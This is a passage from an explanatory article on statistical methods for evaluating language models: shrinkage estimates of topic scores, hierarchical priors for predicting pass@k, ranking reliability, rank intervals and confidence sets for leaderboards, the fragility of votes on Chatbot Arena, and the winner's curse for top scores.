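Suppose the regression predicts 60% for a topic, the model scores 80%, and true accuracies typically differ from predictions by 10 points, so A is 0.1² = 0.01. With ten questions, v is 0.8 × 0.2/10 = 0.016, so the raw score gets a weight of 0.38 and the estimate is 68%. With 100 questions, the weight rises to 0.86 and the estimate to 77%.

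Fogliato and colleagues tried this on four small open models and 12 multiple-choice datasets, including MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending for a passage) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). Where a dataset had no topics, they grouped questions with similar wording. They drew 1,000 small samples from each dataset and compared the estimates with the model's accuracy on all the questions in each topic. On average, the combined estimate had a squared error 30% lower than the raw score and 20% lower than the regression alone. The raw score would need about 43% more questions per topic to get the same 30% reduction.

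The gain was smaller when every topic had the same number of questions. On a typical dataset, the combined estimate reduced squared error by 19% with ten questions per topic, 16% with 20, and 14% with 50. The regression alone was 10% better than the raw score with ten questions but 52% worse with 50. The best weighted average of two estimates with similar, independent errors has about half the squared error of either. The 19% reduction with ten questions is well short of that, perhaps because ten answers give only a rough estimate of the noise.

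In effect, the regression mostly pulled a model's score on each topic toward that model's own average. For a given model, the predictions were nearly the same on every topic. Removing the question text or the task constants made little difference, while removing the model constants or the confidence scores worsened the predictions most.

Shrinkage didn't always help. On the BIG-bench tasks that require written answers, the combined estimate had 60% more squared error than the raw score. Those tasks have many questions, so the raw scores were already accurate. The regression was nearly 20 times worse, so giving it even a little weight made the combined estimate less accurate. The James–Stein guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the noise variances are known and equal.

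The 95% confidence intervals for the combined estimates were about 20% narrower than those for the raw scores, but less reliable. The raw intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the combined estimates' intervals did so at least 90% of the time on most datasets. Some of the narrowing may just reflect lower coverage, since an ordinary 90% interval is 16% narrower than a 95% one. The method is also designed to give 95% coverage averaged over all topics. Coverage can be lower for a particular topic, such as the one on which a model seems weakest, and Fogliato and colleagues warn against using the intervals to test individual topics.

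Later work has extended the idea to evaluations with several levels, such as questions within tasks within subject areas. *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, offers a general set of hierarchical Bayesian models meant partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. NIST's mixed models also pool information in this way.

### Pooling across tasks to estimate pass@k

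Evaluators of coding and math models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits tasks where a program can check the answers, because the user needs only one that works. It also matters for safety, since an attacker can try a harmful request many times.

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this probability over its tasks. Putting the average p into the formula instead can give a much higher figure. For example, if a model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, its pass@10 is 50%, but the formula gives 99.9% for the average p of 0.5.

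The standard estimate of pass@k needs at least k attempts at every task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the estimate is the chance that k of a model's attempts at a task, picked at random, include at least one success. Measuring pass@1000 on 150 tasks this way takes at least 150,000 attempts.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, reduce the number of attempts by pooling the tasks. They treat the success rates as draws from a prior distribution, estimate that prior from the results on all the tasks, and use it to predict pass@k. With a beta prior, this is the beta-binomial model that predicted how many tasks Devstral-2 would solve at least once in five tries. If the prior has parameters α and β, the predicted pass@k is

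1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the previous ones failed. The factors get closer to 1 because repeated failures are evidence that the task is hard.

The same prior improves the estimate for a single task. Suppose a model has failed a task five times, and α and β are both 0.5, which puts most success rates near 0 or 1. The model's raw success rate is zero, which would imply that more attempts are pointless. The posterior mean is 0.5/6, or about 8%, and the chance of at least one success in the next five attempts is 28%. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) uses a similar calculation to predict success on 57 problems, with a separate prior for each model.

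In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) used such a prior to predict pass@k for values of k up to 1,000 from a total of 10,000 attempts across all the problems. Estimating pass@1000 directly would take 10 to 20 times as many. They used existing data with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, drawn from programming contests, math competitions and harmful requests.

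Kazdan and colleagues' predictions were closer to the truth than those of two earlier methods. One of these, which fits a straight line to pass@k on logarithmic scales, sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The prior may not explain all of the improvement, because Kazdan and colleagues also changed how they allocated attempts. They always chose a problem with the fewest successes so far, while the earlier methods spread attempts evenly across problems. The researchers found it hard to separate the two effects on the real data.

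### Where pass@k predictions go wrong

For large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on tasks with very small success rates. A task with p = 0.01 is almost certain to yield a success within 1,000 attempts, but one with p = 0.001 still has a 37% chance of yielding none. In 16 attempts, a model will usually fail both tasks every time, so 16 attempts provide little evidence for distinguishing them.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that adding more tasks doesn't solve this problem. If p is a task's success rate, n attempts per task can determine the averages across tasks of p, p², ..., pⁿ, which are enough to calculate pass@k for k up to n. For larger k, pass@k also depends on averages of higher powers, which the data usually can't determine even with unlimited tasks. A beta prior has two parameters, so two attempts per task are enough to fit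 it. But with only two attempts, any prediction beyond pass@2 depends on the assumption that success rates follow a beta distribution.

Singh and Singh used the same kind of 10,000-attempt data to calculate the range of possible answers. On MATH, a set of math problems, Llama-3-70B, an older open model, left 3.1% unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The distribution of successes in 16 attempts is compatible with any unsolved share from 0.003% to 7.6%. With 64 attempts, the range narrows to 3.08% to 3.19%.

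They also fitted a beta prior to the distribution of successes in 64 attempts and predicted the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. They used the expected distribution instead of a random sample of attempts, so the prediction errors come from the shape of the prior, not from sampling noise.

| Benchmark and model | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Prediction from beta prior |
|---|---|---|
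| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 8.7% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.001% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 68.1% | 72.3% |

(The middle column uses slightly smoothed success rates, which is why one entry is 3.0% instead of 3.1%.)

The worst relative error is on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the prediction is about 200 times too low. One of the 127 problems had a success rate of 0.13%, and all the others were above 20%. A beta prior fitted mainly to the easy problems gives almost no probability to a success rate that low. Singh and Singh show that 64 attempts per problem are enough in this case to determine the true figure almost exactly, so the prior lost information that was in the data. The James–Stein rule has a similar effect on outliers.

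As estimates of pass@1000, the four predictions are off by 0.2 to 4.2 percentage points, which is accurate enough for many comparisons of capability. But someone who needs to know how often a system will fail after many attempts, or how often an attack will still succeed, can't rely on a figure that is 200 times too low.

A beta prior causes a different kind of error when some tasks are impossible for a model. It gives every task a nonzero chance of success, so predicted pass@k approaches 100% as k grows. A zero-inflated prior instead gives some share of the tasks a success rate of exactly zero and the rest success rates that follow a beta distribution. Suppose that share is 20% and the other success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Predicted pass@k then levels off at 80%. A solvable task has a 1 in 6 chance of producing five failures in a row, so a task that has failed five times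 has a 60% chance of being impossible.

Verine and colleagues found zero inflation most useful where many success rates were at or near zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also includes it as an option for estimating task difficulty from a small pilot. But no number of failures proves that a task is impossible. On CodeContests, Llama-3-70B never solved 87 of the 140 programming problems in 10,000 attempts. If those success rates are exactly zero, the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts is 71.3% instead of 68.1%.

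The prior also has to come from suitable tasks. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) estimates how often a prompt will work on a new task from only a few examples. It reports that a prior built from a whole collection of tasks is poorly calibrated for the new one, and that without a prior, the first few results sway the estimate too much. It therefore builds the prior from similar tasks.

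### A prior from one deterministic answer

Hariri and colleagues also ranked models using a prior taken from another set of answers by the same model. The basic version of their estimator, called Bayes@N for N runs per question, adds the two imaginary answers described earlier, one right and one wrong. *Don't Pass@k* found that this version reached a stable ranking sooner than pass@k. On one set of 30 math problems, it needed about 44 runs on average, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70. This advantage doesn't come from shrinkage, because the basic version ranks models in the same order as their plain averages. Bayes@N's error bars cover only run noise, not question noise.

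A more informative prior can change the order. In their ranking study of 20 models on four sets of 30 competition problems, Hariri and colleagues had each model answer every question once by greedy decoding, in which it always picks the most probable next token. This gives a nearly deterministic answer. They then added it to the prior as one extra result. If the greedy answer is g (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and c of the N sampled runs are right, the estimate for the question is

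(1 + g + c) / (3 + N).

With a single sampled run, this ranks models by the sum of their greedy accuracy and their sampled accuracy, with equal weight on each.

Hariri and colleagues tested the prior by comparing single-run rankings with the ranking by average accuracy over all 80 sampled runs. In the table below, the alignment column gives Kendall's tau between the greedy ranking and that 80-run ranking. The last two columns show how the prior changed the average tau of the single-run rankings and how much it reduced the standard deviation of tau across runs.

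| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Greedy alignment | Change in tau | Less variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrUMO'25 | 59% | 0.77 | +0.049 | 52% |
| AIME'24 | 62% | 0.74 | +0.020 | 42% |
| AIME'25 | 53% | 0.66 | +0.008 | 17% |
| HMMT'25 | 33% | 0.64 | −0.022 | 16% |

The prior made the rankings more stable on all four benchmarks and more accurate on all but HMMT'25. Of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 models, the prior put about five more in the right order on BrUMO'25 and about two fewer on HMMT'25. It helped most on the benchmarks where greedy and sampled answers gave the most similar rankings, but four benchmarks are too few to establish a pattern.

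Some of the gain in stability is automatic, because a model's greedy answers stayed the same in every comparison and half of its combined score therefore couldn't vary. Any errors in the greedy ranking also stayed the same, so they don't show up in a measure of variability. The greedy answers also require an extra run on every question, so a fairer test would compare the prior with two sampled runs.

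The prior did much worse when Hariri and colleagues pooled all 120 questions. Single-run rankings had an average tau of 0.865 without the prior and 0.786 with it. Ignoring ties, that means about 13 pairs of models were in the wrong order without the prior and about 20 with it.

Hariri and colleagues attribute the loss to shrinkage toward the greedy ordering, which is the wrong target when the goal is to rank models by their sampled answers. Suppose model X averages 60% when sampled and 50% when greedy, while model Y averages 57% both ways. X should rank first. With one sampled run and the greedy prior, X averages 55% and Y 57%, so Y tends to come first. These averages leave out the two imaginary answers, which affect both models alike. Adding questions reduces the noise but not this bias, so the wrong order becomes more certain. Adding runs helps because it reduces the weight on the greedy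 answers. With three sampled runs, X averages 57.5% and moves ahead of Y.

This probably explains why pooling the questions made the prior more harmful. A single run on 120 questions gives a more accurate score than a single run on 30, so a prior can improve it less. The formula used by Fogliato and colleagues gives the target less weight when there is less noise, and also bases the weight on how accurate the target has been. Bayes@N always counts the greedy answer as one run per question, regardless of how many questions there are or how misleading the greedy answers are.

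Greedy answers can differ a lot from sampled ones. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored lower at temperature zero. Hariri and colleagues suggest that on hard problems, greedy decoding may miss solutions that sampling sometimes finds. They recommend using the prior only if greedy decoding and sampling rank the models similarly in a small pilot, and using the basic version otherwise.

A prior can also come from an older version of a model. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri and colleagues simulated eight models answering 30 questions, then gave each model a small random update. The old and new rankings had an average tau of 0.88, but the order changed in about 86% of the simulations. Adding one to four runs from the old version improved the ranking when the new version had only a few runs. Adding eight or 16 old runs helped at first but made the ranking worse once the new version had more runs.

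### What applies to pooling across models

None of these tests shrank the scores of different models toward one another. Fogliato and colleagues came closest, because their regression used results from four models at once. But it had a separate constant for each model, and analyzing the models one at a time worked almost as well. The 30% reduction in error therefore comes mainly from pooling topics, so we can't use it to predict how much shrinkage across models would improve a leaderboard. Priors for pass@k describe how a model's success rate varies from task to task, not how skill varies from model to model.

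The loss on HMMT'25 also can't happen under the ordinary James–Stein rule, which keeps the order of the raw scores as long as its shrinkage factor is positive. The greedy prior could change the order because it gave each model its own target. The same risk applies to any method with separate targets, such as one that shrinks a model's score toward its predecessor's or toward a prediction based on its size.

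The spread of a small group is hard to estimate, whatever kind of pooling is used. Fogliato and colleagues also tested their method on eight prediction tasks outside language modeling. The regression alone beat the combined estimate on two of them, both with fewer than ten groups. They suggest this was too few to fit the regression or estimate A well. Many leaderboards are no larger, including the one for ExpertCrowd-SWE.

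## How shrinkage bears on the order of models

On most leaderboards, every model answers the same number of questions, so shrinkage leaves their order unchanged. The amount of shrinkage still shows how far to trust that order. If some models have answered many more questions than others, shrinkage can change the order.

### Why equal trials keep the order

Suppose every score has the same noise variance v and shrinks toward the same target m by the same factor B. For any two models,

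θ̂ᵢ − θ̂ⱼ = [m + B(Xᵢ − m)] − [m + B(Xⱼ − m)] = B(Xᵢ − Xⱼ).

If B is positive, a model with a higher score also gets a higher estimate, so the ranking stays the same. This applies to the James–Stein rule, which estimates one m and one B for all models.

When the noise is normal with equal variance v, a higher score always means a higher posterior mean, unless the prior gives every model the same skill. This holds for a prior of any shape, including the flexible priors that suit mixed populations, because the posterior mean rises with the score at a rate of Var(θ | X)/v, which is positive. Gu and Koenker (2020) prove in *Invidious Comparisons* that, in this case, ranking by the chance of belonging to the top 10%, or any other top share, gives the same order.

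Shrinkage does change how confident we should be about each pair. With a normal prior, the posterior for each model's skill is a bell curve with variance Bv. If model i scored d points more than model j, the chance that it is really more skilled is

Φ(√B × d/√(2v)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The fraction d/√(2v) is the ordinary z-score for the difference, and shrinkage multiplies it by √B.

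In the example of eight models that each answered their own 100 questions, v is 24.75 and B is about 0.26. The leader is 2 points ahead of second place and has a 56% chance of being more skilled, compared with 61% without the factor √B. The factor matters more for the 14-point gap between first and last, where it lowers the chance from 98% to 85%. These figures are calculated as if B were known.

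### How many pairs are in the right order

The reliability B also determines how much of the whole order is likely to be right. Suppose two models are drawn at random from a population where skill and noise are both normally distributed. Let Δ be the difference in their skills and D the difference in their scores. The test orders them correctly if Δ and D have the same sign.

Both differences have mean zero. Δ has variance 2τ², D has variance 2(τ² + v), and their covariance is 2τ² because noise is unrelated to skill. Their correlation is therefore

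2τ² / √(2τ² × 2(τ² + v)) = √B.

To find the chance of matching signs, scale both differences to have variance 1. Call the scaled skill difference U, and write the scaled score difference as √B U + √(1 − B) W, where W is another standard normal variable, independent of U. The point (U, W) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. U is positive on one side of a line through the origin, and the score difference is positive on one side of another. The angle between the two lines is arccos √B, so the signs disagree in two opposite wedges with that angle. Together, the wedges take up a share arccos(√B)/π of the full circle. The chance that the pair is in the right order is the rest:

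1 − arccos(√B)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(√B)/π.

Kendall's tau is the chance of the right order minus the chance of the wrong order, so its expected value is (2/π) arcsin(√B). Statisticians call the general formula for tau Greiner's relation, which *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) credits to a 1909 paper.

For two tests of the same models, the score differences have correlation B, so replacing √B with B gives the earlier formula for the tau between the two tests.

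| Reliability B | Pairs in the true order | Tau with the true order | Pairs in the same order on two tests | Tau between two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 67% | 0.34 | 58% | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.50 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.70 | 80% | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.80 | 86% | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 93% | 0.86 | 90% | 0.80 |

Two tests agree with each other less than either agrees with the true order, because both contain noise. Nobody can observe the true order, but we can estimate how well a test agrees with it from the agreement between two tests. If two tests of the same length have a tau of 0.5, then B is sin(π × 0.5/2), or about 0.71, and the expected tau between either test and the true order is about 0.64.

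When B is close to 1, the share of pairs in the wrong order is roughly √(v/τ²)/π, so halving that share takes about four times as many questions.

### Pairs near the top

The percentages in the table are averages over all pairs, including easy ones like first against last. Leaderboard readers usually care most about the top few models, which are harder to put in order. Those models all scored highly, so they differ less in skill than the group as a whole, but their scores are just as noisy. If the scores follow a bell curve, their variance among the top tenth is 17% of that in the whole group. With a reliability of 0.8, two models picked at random from the top tenth are in the right order about 70% of the time, compared with 85% for two from the whole group.

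Adjacent models in the middle of the ranking can be even harder to separate, because a bell curve is most crowded there. With 20 models and the same reliability, the chance that the order is right is about 70% for first and second place but 57% for tenth and eleventh.

Real leaderboards are often crowded at the top as well. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) used question-by-question results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, to check how many pairs of models a strict statistical test could put in order after half of the MMLU questions. The test established 50% of the orderings seen on the full benchmark for the twenty highest-scoring models, and 91% for twenty models spread across the leaderboard.

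On ExpertCrowd-SWE, where B is about 0.98, the formula implies that about 95% of the 21 pairs of models are in the right order. That leaves about one pair in the wrong order, most likely among the three nearly tied models at the bottom.

### When models have answered different numbers of questions

When models answer different numbers of questions, their scores differ in reliability, and the proof that shrinkage keeps the order no longer applies. Suppose latent skill in a population of models has a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 6 points. Model A scores 70% on 40 questions, and model B scores 66% on 1,000.

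| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 70% | 66% |
| Questions | 40 | 1,000 |
| Noise variance (squared points) | 52.5 | 2.2 |
| Reliability | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Estimated skill | 61.1% | 65.4% |
| Posterior standard deviation (points) | 4.6 | 1.5 |

Shrinkage reduces model A's lead over the population mean from 15 points to about 6, and model B's from 11 to more than 10. This reverses their order, as it did for two of the golfers. The chance that B is the more skilled model is 81%. Comparing only the two scores, without using the population, would put it at 29%.

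This reversal depends on the number of questions and on the prior. Under the same prior, Model A would need to score 70% on about 130 questions to stay ahead. It would also stay ahead with 40 questions if the population mean were above about 63%, because shrinkage would then lower its estimate less. So before accepting a reversal like this, it is worth checking whether the population is a sensible comparison group for the model that moved.

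### Different goals give different rankings

Unequal noise also means that the best ranking depends on its purpose. Models should be ranked by their posterior means if the aim is to choose the most skilled one. Gu and Koenker describe an early formulation by Bahadur in which the penalty for a choice is the highest skill in the group minus the average skill of those chosen. Choosing the model with the highest posterior mean minimizes the expected penalty.

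Someone who wants to find exceptional models may prefer a different order, based on each model's chance of reaching a skill cutoff. This order can change with the cutoff. In the population above, the cutoff for the top 1% is about 69%. Model A has a 4.5% chance of reaching it and model B only 0.7%, because B's skill is known much more precisely and is probably below the cutoff. The cutoff for the top 10% is 62.7%, which A has a 37% chance of reaching and B a 97% chance.

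Gu and Koenker show that when the number of models to select is fixed, ranking them by their chance of being above the cutoff minimizes the expected number of models wrongly included or left out. They also consider a penalty that gives more weight to missing a better model, which leads to yet another ranking when some scores are noisier than others.

Laird and Louis (1989), in *Empirical Bayes Ranking Methods*, treat the rank itself as the thing to estimate. A model's expected rank is

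1 + the sum, over every other model, of the chance that the other model is more skilled.

If posteriors are independent bell curves with means μ and standard deviations t, the chance that model j is more skilled than model i is Φ((μⱼ − μᵢ)/√(tᵢ² + tⱼ²)). If we know almost nothing about model i, each of these chances is close to one half, so its expected rank is close to (K + 1)/2, the middle of a group of K models. Models whose skill is uncertain therefore move toward the middle of the ranking, in addition to any movement from shrinking their scores.

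Laird and Louis applied this to 18 British secondary schools, predicting how well a pupil with a verbal reasoning score of 85 would do at each. One school came first on the raw predictions, with 36.1 points. But none of its pupils scored near 85, so the prediction was an extrapolation with a standard error of 12.6. Shrinkage reduced the prediction to 9.6 and moved the school to 14th.

Two other schools show how posterior means and expected ranks can disagree. One had a posterior mean of 12.8 with a standard deviation of 2.8, and the other had 12.3 with a standard deviation of 1.2. The first had the higher mean but the worse expected rank, at 5.4 compared with 5.1. This more uncertain school is already near the top, so it would gain only a few places if it were much better than predicted, but would fall past many others if it were much worse. With only two schools or models, the two criteria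 always agree, since the one with the higher posterior mean is also more likely to be better.

Laird and Louis conjectured that sorting by expected rank minimizes the expected sum of squared differences between the assigned and true ranks, when the assigned ranks must be 1 to K, each used once. To prove this, let rᵢ be the assigned rank and R̄ᵢ the expected rank. The expected sum is then Σ(rᵢ − R̄ᵢ)² plus a constant. Since Σrᵢ² is the same for every order, minimizing the expected sum means making ΣrᵢR̄ᵢ as large as possible. Pairing the largest r with the largest R̄, the next largest with the next, and so on does this.

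| Rank by | What it minimizes |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean | Expected loss of skill from choosing the wrong model |
| Expected rank | Expected sum of squared errors in rank |
| Chance of being above a cutoff | Expected number of models on the wrong side of the cutoff |

Ranking by statistical significance can do much worse than any of these. Gu and Koenker give an example in which 85% of the population has a true value of −1, 10% has 0.5, and 5% has 5. The noise varies from case to case, and the goal is to find the top 5% while limiting false positives. Ranking by the chance of being above the cutoff for the top 5% finds 69% of them, while ranking by the chance of being above zero finds only 39%. The second method favors precisely measured cases slightly above zero, even when that precision shows they can't be near 5.

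Even the best rule makes many mistakes on a noisy test. Gu and Koenker calculate that when skill and noise have equal variances, so that B is 0.5, about 53% of the cases selected as the top tenth don't belong there, even if the prior is known exactly. When the variance of skill is four times that of noise, so that B is 0.8, the figure is 32%. But most of the mistakes are small. When B is 0.5, half of the wrong selections are within about half a standard deviation of the cutoff.

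### Rank intervals from pairwise tests

All the methods so far depend on a prior. Other methods assume nothing about how skill varies across models and report only the parts of the order that the data can establish. For example, a model's rank interval is a range of leaderboard positions compatible with the data.

*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) constructs these intervals by testing each model against every other. Among M models, a model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst possible rank is M minus the number significantly worse.

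A model in a large group is tested against many others, and some of the results could be significant by luck, so the method uses Holm's correction. For a 95% interval, the tests for each end have a total error rate of 2.5%. The correction sorts a model's p-values from smallest to largest. With seven comparisons, the smallest has to be at most 0.025/7, the next at most 0.025/6, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that is too large.

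If the eight models with scores from 62 to 48% this time answer the same 100 questions, with errors correlated at 0.5, the standard error of the difference between any two scores is about 5.0 points. The 14-point gap between first and last has a one-sided p-value of 0.0025, below 0.025/7 ≈ 0.0036. The leader's next largest gap is 12 points, with a p-value of 0.008, above 0.025/6 ≈ 0.0042. So the leader's rank interval is 1 to 7, the last model's is 2 to 8, and each of the other six has an interval of 1 to 8.

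Each interval has at least a 95% chance of containing its model's true rank, but the chance that all eight do can be lower. Neuhof and Benjamini warn that the 95% guarantee for each interval isn't enough for someone who looks at the ranking and then picks out one model's interval, such as the leader's. That person needs a stricter correction that covers all the models together.

The ordinary bootstrap resamples the questions many times and records how each model's rank varies. Neuhof and Benjamini found that it fails when models have equal skill. In simulations with ties, its intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the pairwise tests. The bootstrap treats the observed gaps as real, so the resampled rankings stay too close to an order that arose by chance. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, draw smaller resamples to address this,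 and find that 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified share the top tier.

With a very large benchmark, the tests can separate models whose scores differ too little to matter. In their MMLU study, Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and counting one model as better only if the test shows that its lead exceeds the margin.

Ordinary rank intervals also assume that someone checks the results only once, after a fixed number of questions. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally skilled models and checked their ranking 200 times as results came in. Intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30 to 51% of runs, depending on the test.

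Their alternative tracks an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models. The gambler starts with one unit of money and, on each new question, bets a fixed share of the current total that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model isn't better, the gambler can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that the first model is better, however often anyone checks. The real method averages several bet sizes and combines the pairs to allow for multiple comparisons. In the simulation, the method was wrong in 1.6% of runs.

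This also lets an evaluator stop testing a model early. Khosravi and Huo needed 6.2% of the full set of answers to determine whether each of the 395 models was in the top three on MMLU, because most models were clearly well below it. When they considered only the top twenty models, they needed 31%.

### Predicting a model's rank on a new task

A model's average rank may not predict its rank on a new task well. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore compute intervals in two steps. They first use the pairwise tests to give each model a rank interval on every task, then combine these into a prediction interval for the model's true rank on a new task from the same population.

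For each model, the method takes a low quantile of the lower ends of its task intervals and a high quantile of the upper ends. Neuhof and Benjamini did this with 47 MMLU subjects, using the 12th smallest lower end and the 36th smallest upper end. The 48 lower ends, including the one for a new subject, are equally likely to come in any order, so the chance that the new one is below the 12th of the original 47 is at most 12/48, or 25%. The chance that the new upper end is above the 36th is also at most 25%. With another 5% allowed for errors in the new subject's own interval, the prediction is right at least 45% of the time.

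This is a weak guarantee, but actual coverage is usually higher. In simulations with the same quantile setting but no ties or correlated skills, the intervals contained the true rank on 73 to 99% of new tasks. To guarantee 90% coverage for the MMLU data, the interval would have to run from the smallest of the 47 lower ends to the largest of the upper ends, so a single unusual subject could make it very wide.

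More questions per subject make the task intervals narrower, but they don't make a model's rank more consistent from subject to subject. Ranks varied with the subject for every model except Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which did well throughout. The tests separated the 15 models into several distinct groups on high school macroeconomics but couldn't separate them on abstract algebra.

The same prediction interval can come from very different results. On TabArena, which compares 44 methods for analyzing tables of data, two of the leading methods, CAT and RealMLP, had identical intervals. CAT had wide intervals on most datasets, so its rank was hard to determine. RealMLP's rank was clearer on some datasets, especially those that involved predicting a number. That is a reason to choose RealMLP for a new problem of that kind, but readers can't see this from the combined intervals alone.

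### Confidence sets for the best model

Often people only want to know which model is best. A 95% confidence set for the best model is a list that contains the most skilled model at least 95% of the time. One method for constructing it, multiple comparisons with the best, drops any model whose score trails another's by more than a set margin. The margin must be large enough that the best model would rarely fall that far behind by chance.

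When the eight models answer the same questions, the margin is about 2.34 standard errors of a difference, or 11.6 points. The models that scored 50% and 48% trail the leader by more than that, which excludes them and leaves six. If each model answers separate questions, the margin rises to 16.5 points and all eight remain.

| | Separate questions | Shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Using the estimated prior** | | |
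| Chance that the leader is better than second place | 56% | 63% |
| Chance that the leader is the best of the eight | 29% | 48% |
| Leader's expected rank | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| **Using no prior** | | |
| Leader's 95% rank interval | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Models in the 95% set for the best | 8 | 6 |

The first three rows are more informative, but only if the prior is about right. With separate questions, the models could all be equally skilled, and each would then have an expected rank of 4.5. The last two rows stay valid in that case, but they give little information about which models are ahead.

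*The Leaderboard Lottery* applies this kind of confidence set to six tasks modeled on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. When the study resampled the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the task. The 95% confidence sets contained 8 to 35 models.

These figures show that first place is often weak evidence of being the best, but they don't show how far the leader's skill falls below the highest. If twenty models had almost the same skill, the best would finish first only about 5% of the time, but any of the others would be almost as good. In the earlier example of twenty models, the leader's skill was on average only about 2 points below the highest. That gap should matter more to anyone choosing a model than the chance of having picked the best one.

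### Leaderboards based on votes

Some leaderboards rank models by votes instead of right answers. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which says that model i beats model j with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The scores are the values of θ that make the observed votes most likely. Models meet different opponents and can receive different numbers of votes, so the noise in their scores varies and shrinkage could change their order.

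In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how few votes someone would have to remove to change which model ranked first. Because trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm that the order had changed.

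Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) changed which model ranked first. In both votes, one of the two leading versions of GPT-4 had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote's influence on a model's score grows with the difference between the result and the predicted chance of winning. That difference is about 0.5 for a loss to an equal and almost 1 for a loss to a far weaker model.

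| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more robust because it used expert judges and carefully written questions. They also found that robustness depends on the gap between scores, so MT-bench may have been more robust partly because the scores of its top two models were further apart.

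The result mostly shows that the two models were practically tied. If a model had 4,000 votes at roughly even odds, luck alone would typically change its number of wins by about 32, so a lead that depends on two votes is far too small to trust. The result doesn't mean that losing two random votes would be likely to change the leader, because the removed votes were the ones whose loss hurt the leader most.

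But a result isn't necessarily unreliable just because removing a small share of the data would reverse it. On an ordinary benchmark, removing just over 2% of the questions always reverses a 2-point lead if they are all questions that only the leader got right. That is true whatever the number of questions. A 2-point lead on 100 questions could easily be luck, but on 10,000 shared questions, with the same pattern of answers as in the earlier paired example, it would be four standard errors. The share of questions that must be removed depends only on the size of the lead, so a standard error is still needed to judge how much of the lead could be luck.

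Votes can also establish a clear leader. Neuhof and Benjamini calculated rank intervals for 45 models from a later set of about 140,000 Arena votes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, came first, and its interval contained only rank 1. The interval for OpenAI's o3, in second place, ran from 2 to 7, and the interval for the model in 11th place ran from 9 to 20.

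## Why the top score is overstated and how far shrinkage corrects it

A leaderboard can have the right model in first place and still give it too high a score. Each model's score is right on average, but the top score usually reflects good luck as well as high skill. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

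The bias is easiest to calculate for k models with the same latent skill θ. Their scores differ only by luck, so the top score is θ plus the largest of k errors. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard error σ/√N, the expected top score is

θ + gₖ × σ/√N,

where gₖ is the average of the largest of k standard normal draws. The second term is the bias, and it falls as 1/√N.

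To see how gₖ grows, let M be the largest of the draws Z₁ to Zₖ, and let t be any positive number. Since exp(tM) is one of the k values exp(tZᵢ), it can't exceed their sum, which averages k × exp(t²/2). The exponential function curves upward, so exp(t × gₖ) is at most the average of exp(tM). Taking logarithms gives gₖ ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), so

gₖ ≤ √(2 ln k).

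For very large k, gₖ is close to this bound. The table gives exact values of gₖ and the bias for models that answer 60% of questions correctly.

| Equally skilled models | Bias in standard errors (gₖ) | Bias with 100 questions | Bias with 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 1.4 points |
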